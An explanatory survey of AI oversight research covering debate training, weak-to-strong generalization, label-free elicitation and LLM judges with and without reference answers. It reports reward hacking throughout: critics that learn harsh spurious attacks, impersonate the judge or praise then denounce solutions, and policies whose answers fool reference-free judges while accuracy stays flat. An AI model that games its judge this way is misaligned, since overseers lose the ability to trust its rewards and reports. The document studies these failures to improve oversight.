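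A decisive objection can fit within a 100-word limit. In one published debate, the policy minimised an expression by using the smallest value that a sum might take. The critic pointed out that the sum can't reach that value, and the judge checked this and rejected the solution. But some errors take more than 100 words to explain. The judge also has to rule on the final answer, not the reasoning, so it may still need to solve the problem itself after accepting an objection.

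Even with the limits, the critic used capital letters and declared flaws "irrefutable". In the blog post about the study, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the ideal critic to a defence attorney who argues as forcefully as possible whether or not the client is guilty. They accept that the critic may lie, because they deploy only the policy. They admit that their critics fell short of this ideal.

A team in the MATS research mentoring programme ran a similar experiment and saw more serious hacking. The policy and critic were both Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the judge was either the same model or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. With the weak judge, the policy's accuracy on new problems was higher than with single-player training but lower than with RLVR, as in the DeepMind study. But the judge became less reliable and increasingly rejected correct solutions.

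The critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotional language. In the version with a rebuttal, it also learned to call the solution correct in its first speech and then denounce it in its last, when the policy could no longer reply. The team blamed the rules, under which the critic always gains from a rejection and speaks last.

The policy could improve while the judge got worse because the training algorithm compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those with above-average rewards. Suppose four of eight attempts are correct, and the judge accepts correct solutions 10% of the time and wrong ones 2% of the time. The average reward is then 0.06, and on average correct attempts score 0.04 above that and wrong ones 0.04 below. Although the judge rejects nearly everything, training still favors correct solutions. The policy would stop improving if the critic made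 the judge reject correct and wrong solutions equally often.

In both studies, critics could help the policy but also tried to hack the judge. The studies differ on whether the judge withstands this. Kenton and colleagues suggest that saturation explains part of the difference. The Qwen model could already solve most of the MATS team's problems, which came from an older benchmark, MATH, and they believe the team had to limit the model's reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. Some of that policy's gains may therefore have come from learning to fit its reasoning within the limit, whereas Kenton and colleagues' policy still had mathematics to learn.

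The judges also differed. DeepMind's judge solved problems about as well as the untrained policy, whereas Llama 3.1 8B was much worse at solving them than the models it judged. The Qwen judge, by contrast, was almost perfect at the start, so debate and single-player training both produced fairly accurate rewards and gave similar results. Spurious attacks also appeared with this judge, but more slowly.

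These explanations are plausible, but the studies also used different models, training methods and limits on the critic's output. The MATS results come from a single random seed. Letting the critic speak last can't be the whole explanation, because the critic also spoke last in DeepMind's main experiment.

### Does the critic need training?

Debate is meant to improve as both sides get stronger, so a trained critic should be more useful than one that is only prompted. Researchers at Arcadia Alignment tested this in 2026 without training any model. They used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes several responses and the one the judge rates highest is kept. This imitates some of the pressure of training with less compute.

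For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some experiments, 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker open model scored each debate by its probability of answering "yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. Selecting the best of 10 solutions means drawing 10 with replacement and keeping the one with the highest score. For a solution that ranks k-th from the bottom among 50, the probability of selection is

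(k/50)¹⁰ − ((k − 1)/50)¹⁰.

The top solution therefore wins about 18% of the time, compared with 2% for a random choice. To strengthen the critic, the researchers used the same formula in reverse, favouring critiques that lowered the judge's score. They could then increase the pressure on the policy and on the critic separately.

On programming problems, stronger selection without a critic raised the judge's scores but made the chosen solutions less accurate. Adding a prompted critic reversed the drop in accuracy. Adding a rebuttal improved accuracy further on programming problems and visual puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs. On average, selecting stronger critiques or rebuttals had almost no effect on accuracy.

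The experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit, though. It used only 28 questions, which the researchers had selected using labels so that the policy solved between 5% and 60% of attempts. In several cases, the prompted critic already brought accuracy close to its maximum, leaving little room for a better critic to improve it. The estimates also became noisier as selection grew stronger.

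One problem shows how a better critic can help. The solution used a formula for the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a star-shaped network. A weak critic found no case where the formula failed, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critic tested the formula on a centre with two neighbours and claimed that the true average was 4, not 6 as the formula gave. This lowered the judge's estimate to 0%.

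The formula does fail in that case, but the true average is 5. The walk takes one step to reach the first neighbour and four more on average to reach the other. So the judge reached the right verdict based on a wrong calculation. A reward based on this verdict would be accurate, but a judge that doesn't notice the faulty arithmetic might also accept an invented counterexample to a correct solution.

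A follow-up comment on the study suggests another reason why selecting critiques added so little. Averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques improved accuracy a lot. Selecting the most damaging critique from the same number added little more than averaging did, except on programming problems with a rebuttal. Much of the benefit may come from giving the judge several chances to notice an error, which doesn't require a trained opponent.

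| | Kenton and colleagues | MATS team | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room for the policy to improve | Yes, on hard mathematics | Little, without a limit on its reasoning | Yes at first, but little after adding a critic in some tasks |
| Judge | About as good at solving as the untrained policy | Either far weaker or almost perfect at the start | Weaker, and limited to one word in the main experiments |
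| Optimization | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning, one seed | Selection from samples |
| Policy with a critic | Slightly higher peak, then steady | More accurate with the weak judge | More accurate overall |
| Training or selecting critics | Seemed essential in preliminary runs | Critics learned spurious attacks | No clear benefit |

The last row contains a direct disagreement. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary experiments, a fixed critic did no better than no critic, and they concluded that training the two players together is essential. The results may differ because a model trained with reinforcement learning can learn a trick that works against a fixed critic on every question, such as impersonating the judge. Best-of-N can only choose, for each question, among responses that the original model already writes. A fixed critic could therefore be good enough against selected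 solutions but fail during a long training run. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges this limitation of its method. Kenton and colleagues give no detailed results for their fixed critics, so a full comparison of fixed and trained critics under reinforcement learning would be more informative than either study.

### How much depends on the judge

Kenton and colleagues also repeated their experiment with a weaker judge, which had no private reasoning and was limited to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the policy hacked this judge even faster. Adding one critique helped, and adding a rebuttal from the policy helped more, raising the policy's accuracy almost to the level of debate with the normal judge. The added speeches were often poor, with the critic inventing quotations from the solution and the policy replying with accusations in capital letters. In preliminary runs with the normal judge,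 a rebuttal did not help.

They conclude that hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. But weakening the judge while keeping the policy the same makes the judge both worse in absolute terms and weaker relative to the policy. Wang tried to separate these two effects by pairing policies and judges of different sizes, without a critic. In one comparison, a policy with 0.5 billion parameters was paired with a judge about six times its size, and a policy with 1.5 billion with a judge about five times its size. If the gap were decisive, the first judge should have lasted at least as long as the second, but its policy fooled it 3.5 times sooner.

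Across 12 combinations, judges that were initially better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones ended up being fooled less. The correlation was −0.69, with a wide interval of −0.94 to −0.14. There were too few combinations to rule out an effect of the gap between judge and policy. Nearly all the judges were at least as large as the policy, so the results provide little evidence about the case that matters most for scalable oversight, where the policy is far ahead of the judge. They suggest that a developer should test how well a judge recognises wrong solutions rather than rely on its size relative to the policy.

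That test requires labels, as did every measurement of accuracy or MCC in these studies. For tasks such as open-ended research, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training with small models and using a stronger model's verdicts in place of the missing answers. This would let researchers study debate on tasks that no program can check. But if the small judge and the stronger model share a bias, a policy that exploits it would appear to improve.

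## Where do true labels enter weak-to-strong training?

Debate and RLAIF keep a judge involved throughout training. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker model labels examples in advance, and a stronger model learns from those labels, including the wrong ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) introduced the method and found that the stronger model usually became more accurate than the weaker one. The stronger model saw no true labels during this training, but the researchers used true labels at several other points. Someone overseeing a superhuman system could not use them at most of those points.

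### How the method works

The weak model stands in for human supervisors, and the strong model for a system that has surpassed them.

1. The researchers fine-tune a small model, the teacher, on true labels.
2. The teacher labels new examples and makes some mistakes.
3. A large pretrained model, the student, trains on the teacher's labels.
4. Another copy of the large model trains on true labels. Its score is the ceiling.
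5. The researchers score all three models against true labels on a test set.

A student that copied its teacher perfectly would be no better than the teacher. Burns and colleagues hoped the student would do better because a large pretrained model may already represent the relevant concept. If it can write complicated code, it can probably also judge whether code follows the user's instructions, so the teacher's labels only have to elicit that ability.

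*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) explains how a teacher's labels could help the student with examples that the teacher gets wrong. Some examples contain both an easy pattern, which either model can use, and a hard one, which only the student can use. Suppose a film review is sarcastic and contains the word "terrible". A teacher that relies on that word will label the review correctly, and the student can learn from the label that the sarcasm indicates a negative review. The student can then classify sarcastic reviews that don't contain such a word. In a synthetic test, adding examples with both patterns barely changed the teacher's accuracy but greatly improved the student's.

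Burns and colleagues introduced the performance gap recovered, with the teacher's score as the floor:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

In a side experiment on recognising images, the teacher was 56.6% accurate, the student 64.2% and the ceiling 74.9%. The PGR was therefore (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6), or about 42%. A student with a higher PGR can still be less accurate. A smaller student with the same teacher had a PGR of 58% because its ceiling was just 63.7%, but it was only 60.7% accurate.

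The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, so the results are now mostly of historical interest. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students could recover more than 40% of the gap when they were close in size to their teachers, but they recovered almost none with the smallest teachers. Results were worst in reward modeling, where the student predicted which of two ChatGPT responses people preferred. Students usually recovered about 10% of that gap and almost never more than 20%.

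On the language tasks, the researchers got much better results by training the student partly on its own answers:

target = (1 − α) × teacher's label + α × student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1

For the largest students, α, the weight on the student's own prediction, rose to 0.75. If the teacher gives a claim a 30% chance of being true and the student leans towards true, the student's prediction is rounded to 1 and the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student learns to disagree with the teacher. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this confidence loss raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) from about 25% to nearly 80%.

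### Every use of true labels

| Purpose | What Burns and colleagues did | Would a real overseer have these labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | Fine-tuned it on true labels for the same kind of question | No; people would rely on their own judgement |
| Balancing the data | Evened out true and false answers in the language tasks | No, though they could estimate the proportions |
| Choosing methods and settings | Checked many versions against true labels | Only for other tasks with known answers |
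| Stopping training | Used the teacher's labels for language tasks, and true labels only for comparison | No |
| Training the ceiling | Fine-tuned the large model on true labels | No |
| Final test | Scored every model against true labels | No |

The ceiling and the final test only measure the result, so using true labels for them doesn't help the student. But nobody can calculate PGR without true labels, so an overseer would have to assume that a method with a high PGR on questions with known answers also works on questions whose answers are unknown.

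Training the teacher on true labels is harder to justify as a model of human supervision. The teacher has learned from many correct answers to the same kind of question, so its remaining mistakes are mainly those of a small model. Nobody could give human supervisors the correct answers to superhuman problems, and the supervisors' mistakes might be quite different from a small model's. Burns and colleagues suggest checking the results with other weak supervisors, such as third-grade children supervising today's best models.

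True labels enter when they are used to balance the data. The confidence loss rounds the student's answers so that exactly half of each batch counts as true, which makes sense only if about half really are. Balancing the data made little difference in most cases but helped considerably in a few.

The researchers are open about how often they compared their methods with the truth. As a safeguard, they held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks while developing the methods. This is a fair imitation of an overseer who develops a method on tasks with known answers and then applies it to a new one. (A later section returns to the risks of repeated scoring with Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), in which language models do the research.)

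Even with this safeguard, a method that works on most tasks can fail on another. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) tried the confidence loss on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. With a GPT-2 teacher, the student scored 62.2%, below the teacher's 64.9%, for a PGR of −11%. With a better teacher on the same questions, PGR was +33%. An overseer without true labels would not know whether the student had done better or worse than its teacher.

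### When to stop training

A student can learn the task first and its teacher's mistakes later. When the student was much stronger than its teacher, Burns and colleagues saw accuracy rise and then fall during the first pass through the training data. Someone with true labels can stop training at the peak, which Burns and colleagues call "cheating".

On the language tasks, stopping when performance on the true labels peaked gave a PGR about 15 points higher than training to the end, and about 10 points higher than stopping according to the teacher's labels on held-out examples. Stopping by the teacher's labels, the legitimate rule, therefore captured only about a third of the possible gain. In reward modeling, where the main runs used no early stopping, using the true labels to decide when to stop added about 5 points. As with the debate checkpoints, measurement noise may make these peaks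 look slightly too high.

The teacher's labels are a poor guide to when to stop training. A student that copies the teacher's mistakes agrees with the teacher more often, so agreement can keep rising after accuracy has started to fall. The confidence loss made the stopping point less important. For large gaps between teacher and student, it reduced the advantage of choosing that point with true labels instead of the teacher's from about 15 points of PGR to about 5.

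EleutherAI, a research group that works with open models, repeated the language experiments with Qwen1.5 0.5B as teacher and Llama 3 8B as student. It divided each dataset into four parts. It used true labels to train the teacher and score the final test, and the teacher's predictions to train the student and decide when to stop training. Burns and colleagues used the same legitimate stopping rule for language tasks.

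In EleutherAI's experiments, the student beat its teacher on all 21 datasets that were hard enough to be informative. Almost nothing EleutherAI added helped consistently, including having the student relabel its training data and then training a fresh copy on the new labels. The confidence loss did better than ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant. EleutherAI concludes that even when a student generalises as intended, verifying this requires a more reliable source of truth than ordinary human supervision.

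Theory supports early stopping in some settings. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves that, in its simplified model with plenty of data, at some point in training the student gets every correctly labelled example right and disagrees with every wrong label. But when to stop depends on properties of the data that an overseer may not know. By contrast, *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that, in its framework, brief training on weak labels does not reliably approach the true answer even as the amount of data grows.

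### Answers in the pretraining data

Burns and colleagues discuss two reasons their results may be too optimistic. One is pretraining leakage. The student's pretraining text very likely included human-written questions similar to those in the tests, along with good answers, so the teacher's labels may have prompted it to recall what people had already written. A superhuman system's most important knowledge may not appear in any human text, and could be harder to draw out.

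This leaks ground truth even though the student's fine-tuning data contains none. The reward-modeling experiments also leaked it in another way. Fine-tuning the student on the text of the responses, without the preferences, raised PGR by 10 to 20 points. But people or stronger models had written some of those responses, so the student was trained on examples of good work.

The students in the image experiment were pretrained on unlabeled images and still became more accurate than their teacher. So a student can surpass its teacher without having seen answers in pretraining. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the success on language tasks came from leakage, and human categories such as animals and vehicles may be unusually easy to recover from images.

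The chess results show that the teacher may add nothing. The models had seen many games by strong players during pretraining, and some students trained by very weak teachers did worse on the puzzles than the same models without fine-tuning. PGR doesn't show this because it compares the student with its teacher, not with its own earlier performance.

### Errors that are easy to copy

The other disanalogy is how easily the student can learn to imitate its teacher's mistakes. Models trained on human text are good at predicting what people will say, so a superhuman model could easily learn to reproduce its supervisors' errors. The students in these experiments had no comparable training in predicting what small models will say. Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones did.

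To see what happens when the student can easily imitate the teacher, Burns and colleagues added the teacher's answer to every question, in a sentence such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" Average PGR fell from about 20% to zero with ordinary training, and from about 80% to 5% with the confidence loss.

Other experiments used sets of labels that were equally accurate but contained different kinds of mistakes. When the mistakes were random, students could become much more accurate than the labels, since there was no pattern to copy. In a simple experiment where the student could reproduce the teacher's reasoning exactly, it was barely more accurate than the labels. Knowing how accurate human supervisors are is therefore not enough to predict how well a student will learn from them. If people consistently prefer confident answers, for example, a student can learn that preference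 much more easily than it can learn random slips.

### Filtering the teacher's labels

In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried to remove bad labels by having the teacher answer each mathematics problem ten times and keeping only the problems on which its answers mostly agreed. They trained the student on these, had it answer the discarded problems, and kept its more consistent answers. They then trained a fresh student on both sets of kept answers.

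On grade-school problems from GSM8K, Llama 3 70B's accuracy rose from 75.2% to 81.5% with this method, and its PGR from 7% to 120%. PGR can exceed 100% because the ceiling is only the score after one kind of training on correct solutions, which may not be the best kind. The gap between teacher and ceiling was also small. The reported figures imply scores of about 74.8% and 80.4%, so each extra point of accuracy added about 18 points of PGR.

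True labels still had a role in choosing the method's threshold for how consistent an answer must be. Setting the threshold too high removes the hard problems. On a harder mathematics dataset, the average difficulty of the remaining problems fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale as the threshold rose, and past a certain point the student's performance dropped. Shi and colleagues report the best results across thresholds, but an overseer without the answers could not tell which results were best.

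Lang and colleagues (2026) instead ignore the teacher's label when the student is probably right. They train a classifier to predict this, using true labels from other datasets. When the classifier is confident that the student is right, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise, it trains on the teacher's label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions. With the GPT-2 teacher, this raised accuracy on science questions from 77.9% to 83.3%, but on BoolQ only from 65.9% to 68.6%.

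This seems a more realistic use of labels, since an overseer will have answers to some questions, just not the ones that matter most. It works only if the classifier remains accurate on the new task. In a test, classifiers trained on three datasets all improved on ordinary weak-to-strong training, but the tasks were still familiar kinds of questions with known answers.

### Eliciting answers with no labels

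If the strong model already knows the answers, the teacher may be unnecessary. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed internal coherence maximization (ICM), which searches for a set of labels that fit together according to a pretrained model. It scores a set of labels D as

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D).

P(D) measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, by adding up the log probabilities it assigns to the labels. I(D) counts contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to a mathematics problem as correct. Without I(D), the search can end up giving every example the same label, because identical labels are useless but perfectly predictable.

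The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks an example, gives it the model's most likely label given the rest, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and sometimes keeps ones that lower it, though less often as the search continues. Wen and colleagues adjusted α based on how quickly the search ran, without checking any true labels.

Training on ICM's labels worked nearly as well as training on true labels. Accuracy was 77.0% against 78.1% for judging grade-school mathematics solutions, and 90.9% against 92.0% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. When predicting whether a man or a woman had written a blog post, the model reached 80%, while people reached 60%. Training on ICM's labels also beat training on human labels at choosing the more helpful and harmless response, by 68.0% to 65.5%. But each human training label came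 from one person, and the "true" test labels were the majority vote of four people, so this last comparison mainly shows that ICM beats a single noisy annotator.

*Unsupervised Elicitation*, a blog post on an earlier version of the work, reported that an assistant trained this way from Claude 3.5 Haiku beat one trained with human supervision. In the revised paper, which used Claude 4 Sonnet, the two assistants were about equal on average. The one trained without labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. Another reward model scored both, so the comparison measures agreement with that model.

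ICM can only find concepts already prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no way to guess this preference, and ICM did no better than chance. For the same reason, people still have to describe the task and check that the model interprets it as intended.

Pretraining leakage is also a particular concern here because the benchmarks are popular and Llama 3's training data is not public. Wen and colleagues point out that the data used to train the Claude assistant was certainly not in the model's pretraining data. That rules out memorised labels in that experiment, but the model was still pretrained on a great deal of human opinion about what makes a response helpful.

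ICM's search may not be needed. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues compared ICM with simpler methods in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*. One of these, bootstrapping, puts the model's own predictions into the prompt as examples, has the model label the data again, and repeats. It produced labels of similar accuracy with much less compute. In a forum discussion of ICM, a mentor of follow-up work became more sceptical that the method succeeds because it predicts labels from one another. The model's existing knowledge probably matters more than the search.

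### Harder tests for label-free methods

Standard benchmarks make label-free elicitation look easier than it is, because truth is usually the most obvious difference between the examples. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built datasets where this convenient assumption and others fail. They tested bootstrapping and several kinds of linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. They did not test ICM or methods that fine-tune the model.

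In one test, the model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a mathematics problem, and the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of them, picked at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation or a change of tense lowered accuracy much less. In another test, the researchers asked whether public statements were factually correct, but nearly all the methods sorted them by political leaning instead.

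Unbalanced training data was also a problem, though not in every case. When 99% or 100% of the examples were safe computer commands, none of the methods that learned from them recognised malicious commands well. However, training only on incorrect mathematics solutions did not hurt some of the probes. A probe trained on labelled comparisons of numbers did well with a large model but poorly with a small one (a later section covers training on easy cases).

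The last test mixed mathematics with political value judgements, which have no agreed answer. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and uncertain about the politics. Every method that used no labels for these tasks was nearly equally confident about both. Combining several probes, or adding labels from an easier task, sometimes helped but did not reliably solve any of the three problems.

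Even these experiments used true labels to set up the "unsupervised" probes. Canavan and colleagues chose which layer of the model to read by measuring performance on ordinary mathematics problems. An unsupervised probe can also separate true claims from false ones without indicating which group is which, so they picked whichever direction scored better. If a probe ranks a true claim above a false one only 30% of the time, the reversed probe does so 70% of the time. These choices favour the probes, so the failures are still convincing, but any success depends partly on labels. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), in its theory of methods such as ICM and debate, similarly describes the search for coherent answers as unsupervised but the full training process as semi-supervised.

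Canavan and colleagues are most concerned about failures that nobody notices. Suppose a developer uses a label-free method to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways that people would miss. The developer would have no labelled cases to test the detector on, so one that had learned to recognise something else could appear to work until it missed a serious violation.

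## Should a reward model or AI judge see the reference answer?

Whether the judge should see the reference answer depends on what the judge is for. A developer who has correct answers and wants accurate rewards should show them to the judge. An experiment on oversight should usually withhold them, because a judge that has the reference can mostly compare answers instead of looking for mistakes. Without a reference, though, judges tend to accept wrong answers that look right, and training a policy on their verdicts makes this much worse. Making the judge write its own answer first almost solved the problem on grade-school mathematics, but it backfired on tasks the judge could not do itself.

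### Four ways to grade an answer

In the earlier counting problem, the correct answer was 400, and the policy submitted 301 because it had removed the multiples of 10 twice. Four kinds of grader would handle this solution differently:

| Grader | What it does with 301 | What its verdict measures |
|---|---|---|
| Checker | Compares 301 with 400 by a fixed rule and rejects it | Whether the final answer matches the reference |
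| Judge shown the reference | Reads the solution next to the answer 400 and rejects it | Mostly whether the solution agrees with the reference |
| Judge shown only the solution (reference-free) | Reads the subtraction and may find it convincing | Whether the solution looks correct to the judge |
| Commit-first judge | Counts for itself, then compares | Whether the solution agrees with the judge's own answer |

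A commit-first judge that makes the same double subtraction will accept 301, and it will also reject a policy that answers 400.

Researchers often check answers with a program first and keep a judge model as backup. In *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026), a program compares mathematical answers with the reference, and a judge model grades only the problems whose reference is a description in words. For search questions, the judge rechecks answers that don't exactly match the expected wording.

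A judge that sees the reference answer works as a more flexible checker. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) gave GPT-5 the correct answers to exam questions and had it grade responses. Its grades matched those from fixed rules on 99.31% of the 70,431 responses that the rules could also grade. This is good evidence that the grades are right, but it doesn't show that GPT-5 could have graded the responses without the reference. The study reports no systematic tendency to accept or reject, which seems a little generous, since GPT-5 was more lenient than the rules in 351 of the 483 disagreements.

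Judges don't always follow the reference, however. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and found that judges' scores became unreliable when the reference contradicted what the judge had learned in training. A judge's score can therefore depend on what it learned in training as well as on whether the answer matches the reference.

### Correct, wrong and self-written references

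Krumdick and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, gave judges different references for the same responses. They collected human grades for 1,200 model responses to questions from an existing chatbot benchmark and a new one on business and finance. In one task, a judge saw a correct and an incorrect response and had to say which was more correct. The researchers measured agreement with the human grades using Cohen's kappa:

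κ = 1 − (1 − observed agreement) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two graders agree on 80% of cases and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.6. The table shows kappa for three of the five judges, split by whether the judge answered the question correctly when asked directly.

| Judge | Judge's own answer | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
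| GPT-4o | Correct | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Correct | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Correct | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.52 |

Judges graded more reliably with a self-written reference when it was right, but less reliably when it was wrong. An average over all the questions can hide this harm. GPT-4o's overall kappa rose from 0.47 to 0.64 when it used its own answers as references, even though it became less reliable on the questions it had answered incorrectly. These models are old, but the pattern probably still matters for questions at the edge of a judge's ability.

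A reference's correctness mattered more than whether a person had written it. On questions GPT-4o could answer, kappa was 0.69 with human-written references and 0.61 with GPT-4o answers that people had confirmed, a difference that was not significant. Kappa was 0.50 with an irrelevant reference from another question, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a subtly wrong one. Wrong references mostly made judges reject correct responses, though GPT-4o occasionally overruled the reference. In one case, the reference had swapped the definitions of two retirement products, and GPT-4o pointed this out and marked the response correct.

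The benefit of the human-written references comes partly from the study's design. Krumdick and colleagues told the human graders to treat the reference as correct even if they noticed an error in it, so a judge given that reference was using the same answer key as the graders it had to match. Using the key well still takes some skill, though. Picking whichever response a standard text-comparison model rated most similar to the reference gave a kappa of at most 0.38, while the judges scored between 0.50 and 0.87.

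Krumdick and colleagues recommend having people verify model-written references, which takes less work than writing them. This is sensible for benchmarks, but it doesn't help when nobody can tell whether the reference is right.

### Training against a judge with no reference

Judges that lack a reference often give too much credit, as Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found in tests covering three languages. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied what happens when a policy trains on such verdicts. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters acted as both policy and judge on grade-school mathematics:

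1. The model writes four answers to each training question.
2. The same model judges each answer without seeing the correct one.
3. Training makes the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely.
4. After two rounds, a program checks the policy's answers to 1,319 test questions. Neither the policy nor the judge ever sees the correct answers.

The judge's acceptance rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while true accuracy stayed at about 0.20. Using the judge's verdicts as the reward caused this, because when Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the acceptance rate no longer outpaced accuracy, and accuracy rose by 3 percentage points.

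Zhou deliberately lowered the policy's accuracy by making it answer in a short format without reasoning, to imitate a model at the limit of its ability. With reasoning, the same model started at 84% accuracy on a related set of problems, and the judge overestimated its accuracy by only 9 points after training.

Other judges accepted many of the same mistakes. A 14-billion-parameter model from the same family accepted 77% of the wrong answers, and a panel of three models from different developers accepted 55%, even though all three had to agree. When the panel's verdict was used as the reward, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and a judge outside the panel also accepted wrong answers more often. However, when Zhou repeated the original experiment with Gemma 3 12B as policy and judge, the pass rate became inflated in only three of five runs.

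### How large the gap can get

The judge's pass rate depends on the policy's accuracy *a*, the share of correct answers the judge accepts (the true positive rate, TPR) and the share of wrong answers it accepts (the false positive rate, FPR):

pass rate = a × TPR + (1 − a) × FPR

Before training, 209 of every 1,000 answers were correct. The judge accepted about 201 of these and 515 of the 791 wrong answers, or 716 in total. After training, only 202 of every 1,000 answers were correct, but the judge accepted 938, so it must have accepted at least 736 of the 798 wrong answers.

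Zhou's bound on the gap between pass rate and accuracy is

pass rate − a ≤ 1 − a.

The gap grew from 0.507 to 0.736, and the interesting finding is how close it came to the ceiling, which was 0.798 after training. The bound in this form is simple arithmetic, since a pass rate can't exceed 1, although Zhou describes it as falsifiable.

The judge's mistakes are hard to see when the policy is usually right, as on a saturated benchmark. If the policy is 84% accurate, only 16% of its answers are wrong, so the gap can be at most 0.16, however bad the judge is. After training with reasoning, the judge still accepted 54% of wrong answers.

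### Making the judge commit first

Zhou told the judge to solve the problem itself before scoring, with the policy's answer in view, and the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write its own answer in a fixed format before making any comparison, and accepted the policy's answer only if the two matched. This cut the false positive rate to 1.2%, even though the policy's answer was still visible.

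That test used a subset of 128 questions, so 1.2% is about one wrong answer. But on all 1,319 test questions, a judge that never saw the policy's answer had about the same false positive rate and accepted 97% of correct answers.

Zhou attributes this to anchoring, where seeing an answer biases the judge towards it. The University of New Hampshire's *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation* describes the same problem in people, who usually agree with a machine's assessment if they see it before forming their own.

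If the judge really works independently, it accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake itself:

FPR ≤ 1 − the judge's own accuracy

Zhou's judge could solve 93% of the problems, so its false positive rate should have been at most 7% if it worked independently. The judge that supposedly solved the problems first accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, so it can't have been working independently.

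Some of the improvement may come from extra thinking rather than from commitment. In the Gemma experiments, the ordinary judge could write only 256 tokens, while the model that solved the problems independently could reason and write up to 2,048. A comparison with equal token limits would separate the two effects.

Zhou also used the independent judge's verdicts as the training reward. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs, so the policy did not learn to fool it. But the policy's accuracy hardly changed. Two short rounds of training may have been too few, since even rewarding the true answers had produced only a small gain.

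A commit-first judge in effect checks the policy's answers against its own. Training a policy on its verdicts is therefore similar to weak-to-strong training, with the judge as teacher. In Zhou's experiment, however, the judge solved 93% of the problems and the policy about 20%. This setup is useful for keeping the reward reliable, but it doesn't test whether a judge can supervise a model better than itself.

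### When the judge cannot solve the task

Zhou found that committing to its own solution before judging can hurt a weak judge. On programming problems, a judge picked the best of 16 programs, and hidden tests measured how often its choice was correct. Committing first reduced the gap between pass rate and correctness from 0.378 to 0.227 for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but increased it from 0.588 to 0.637 for a judge with 1.7 billion, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

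A stronger judge can have the same problem. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, had Claude Sonnet 5 write solutions to small Python tasks. In each of 12 rounds, it wrote eight programs, and the two best became the starting point for the next round. Half of a program's score came from tests and half from Claude Opus 4.8 as judge. Gozel counted the programs that scored at least 0.8 but failed a hidden set of tests. Two of the four tasks were so easy that nothing went wrong. The other two gave opposite results:

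| Task | Ordinary judge, two runs | Commit-first judge, two runs | Judge's own solutions, three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 of 96 | 0 and 0 of 96 | 1 correct |
| Reading durations written as text | 37 and 41 of 96 | 50 and 75 of 96 | 0 correct |

On the first task, the faulty programs merged intervals such as 1–2 and 3–4, which don't touch. The ordinary judge found the line responsible and correctly described what it did, but gave this as a reason for full marks. On the second task, the judge's own program accepted malformed durations, so committing to that program first led the judge to reward others with the same fault. In one run, the final programs passed the same share of the hidden checks as the judge's own solution, two thirds.

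Gozel suggests testing a judge in advance by having it solve the tasks and scoring its solutions against hidden checks. The test cost pennies and showed that the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved the interval task on all three attempts, was the better judge for that task. With the ordinary setup, only 4 of 96 programs fooled Haiku.

However, the test predicts less than Gozel claims. Opus solved the interval task in only one of three attempts, yet committing first worked perfectly in both runs. If Opus's true success rate is one in three, it had only a 1-in-9 chance of starting both runs with a correct solution. Opus may have been lucky, or three attempts may be too few to measure the rate. The test also requires known answers, as do the tests of judges in debate training.

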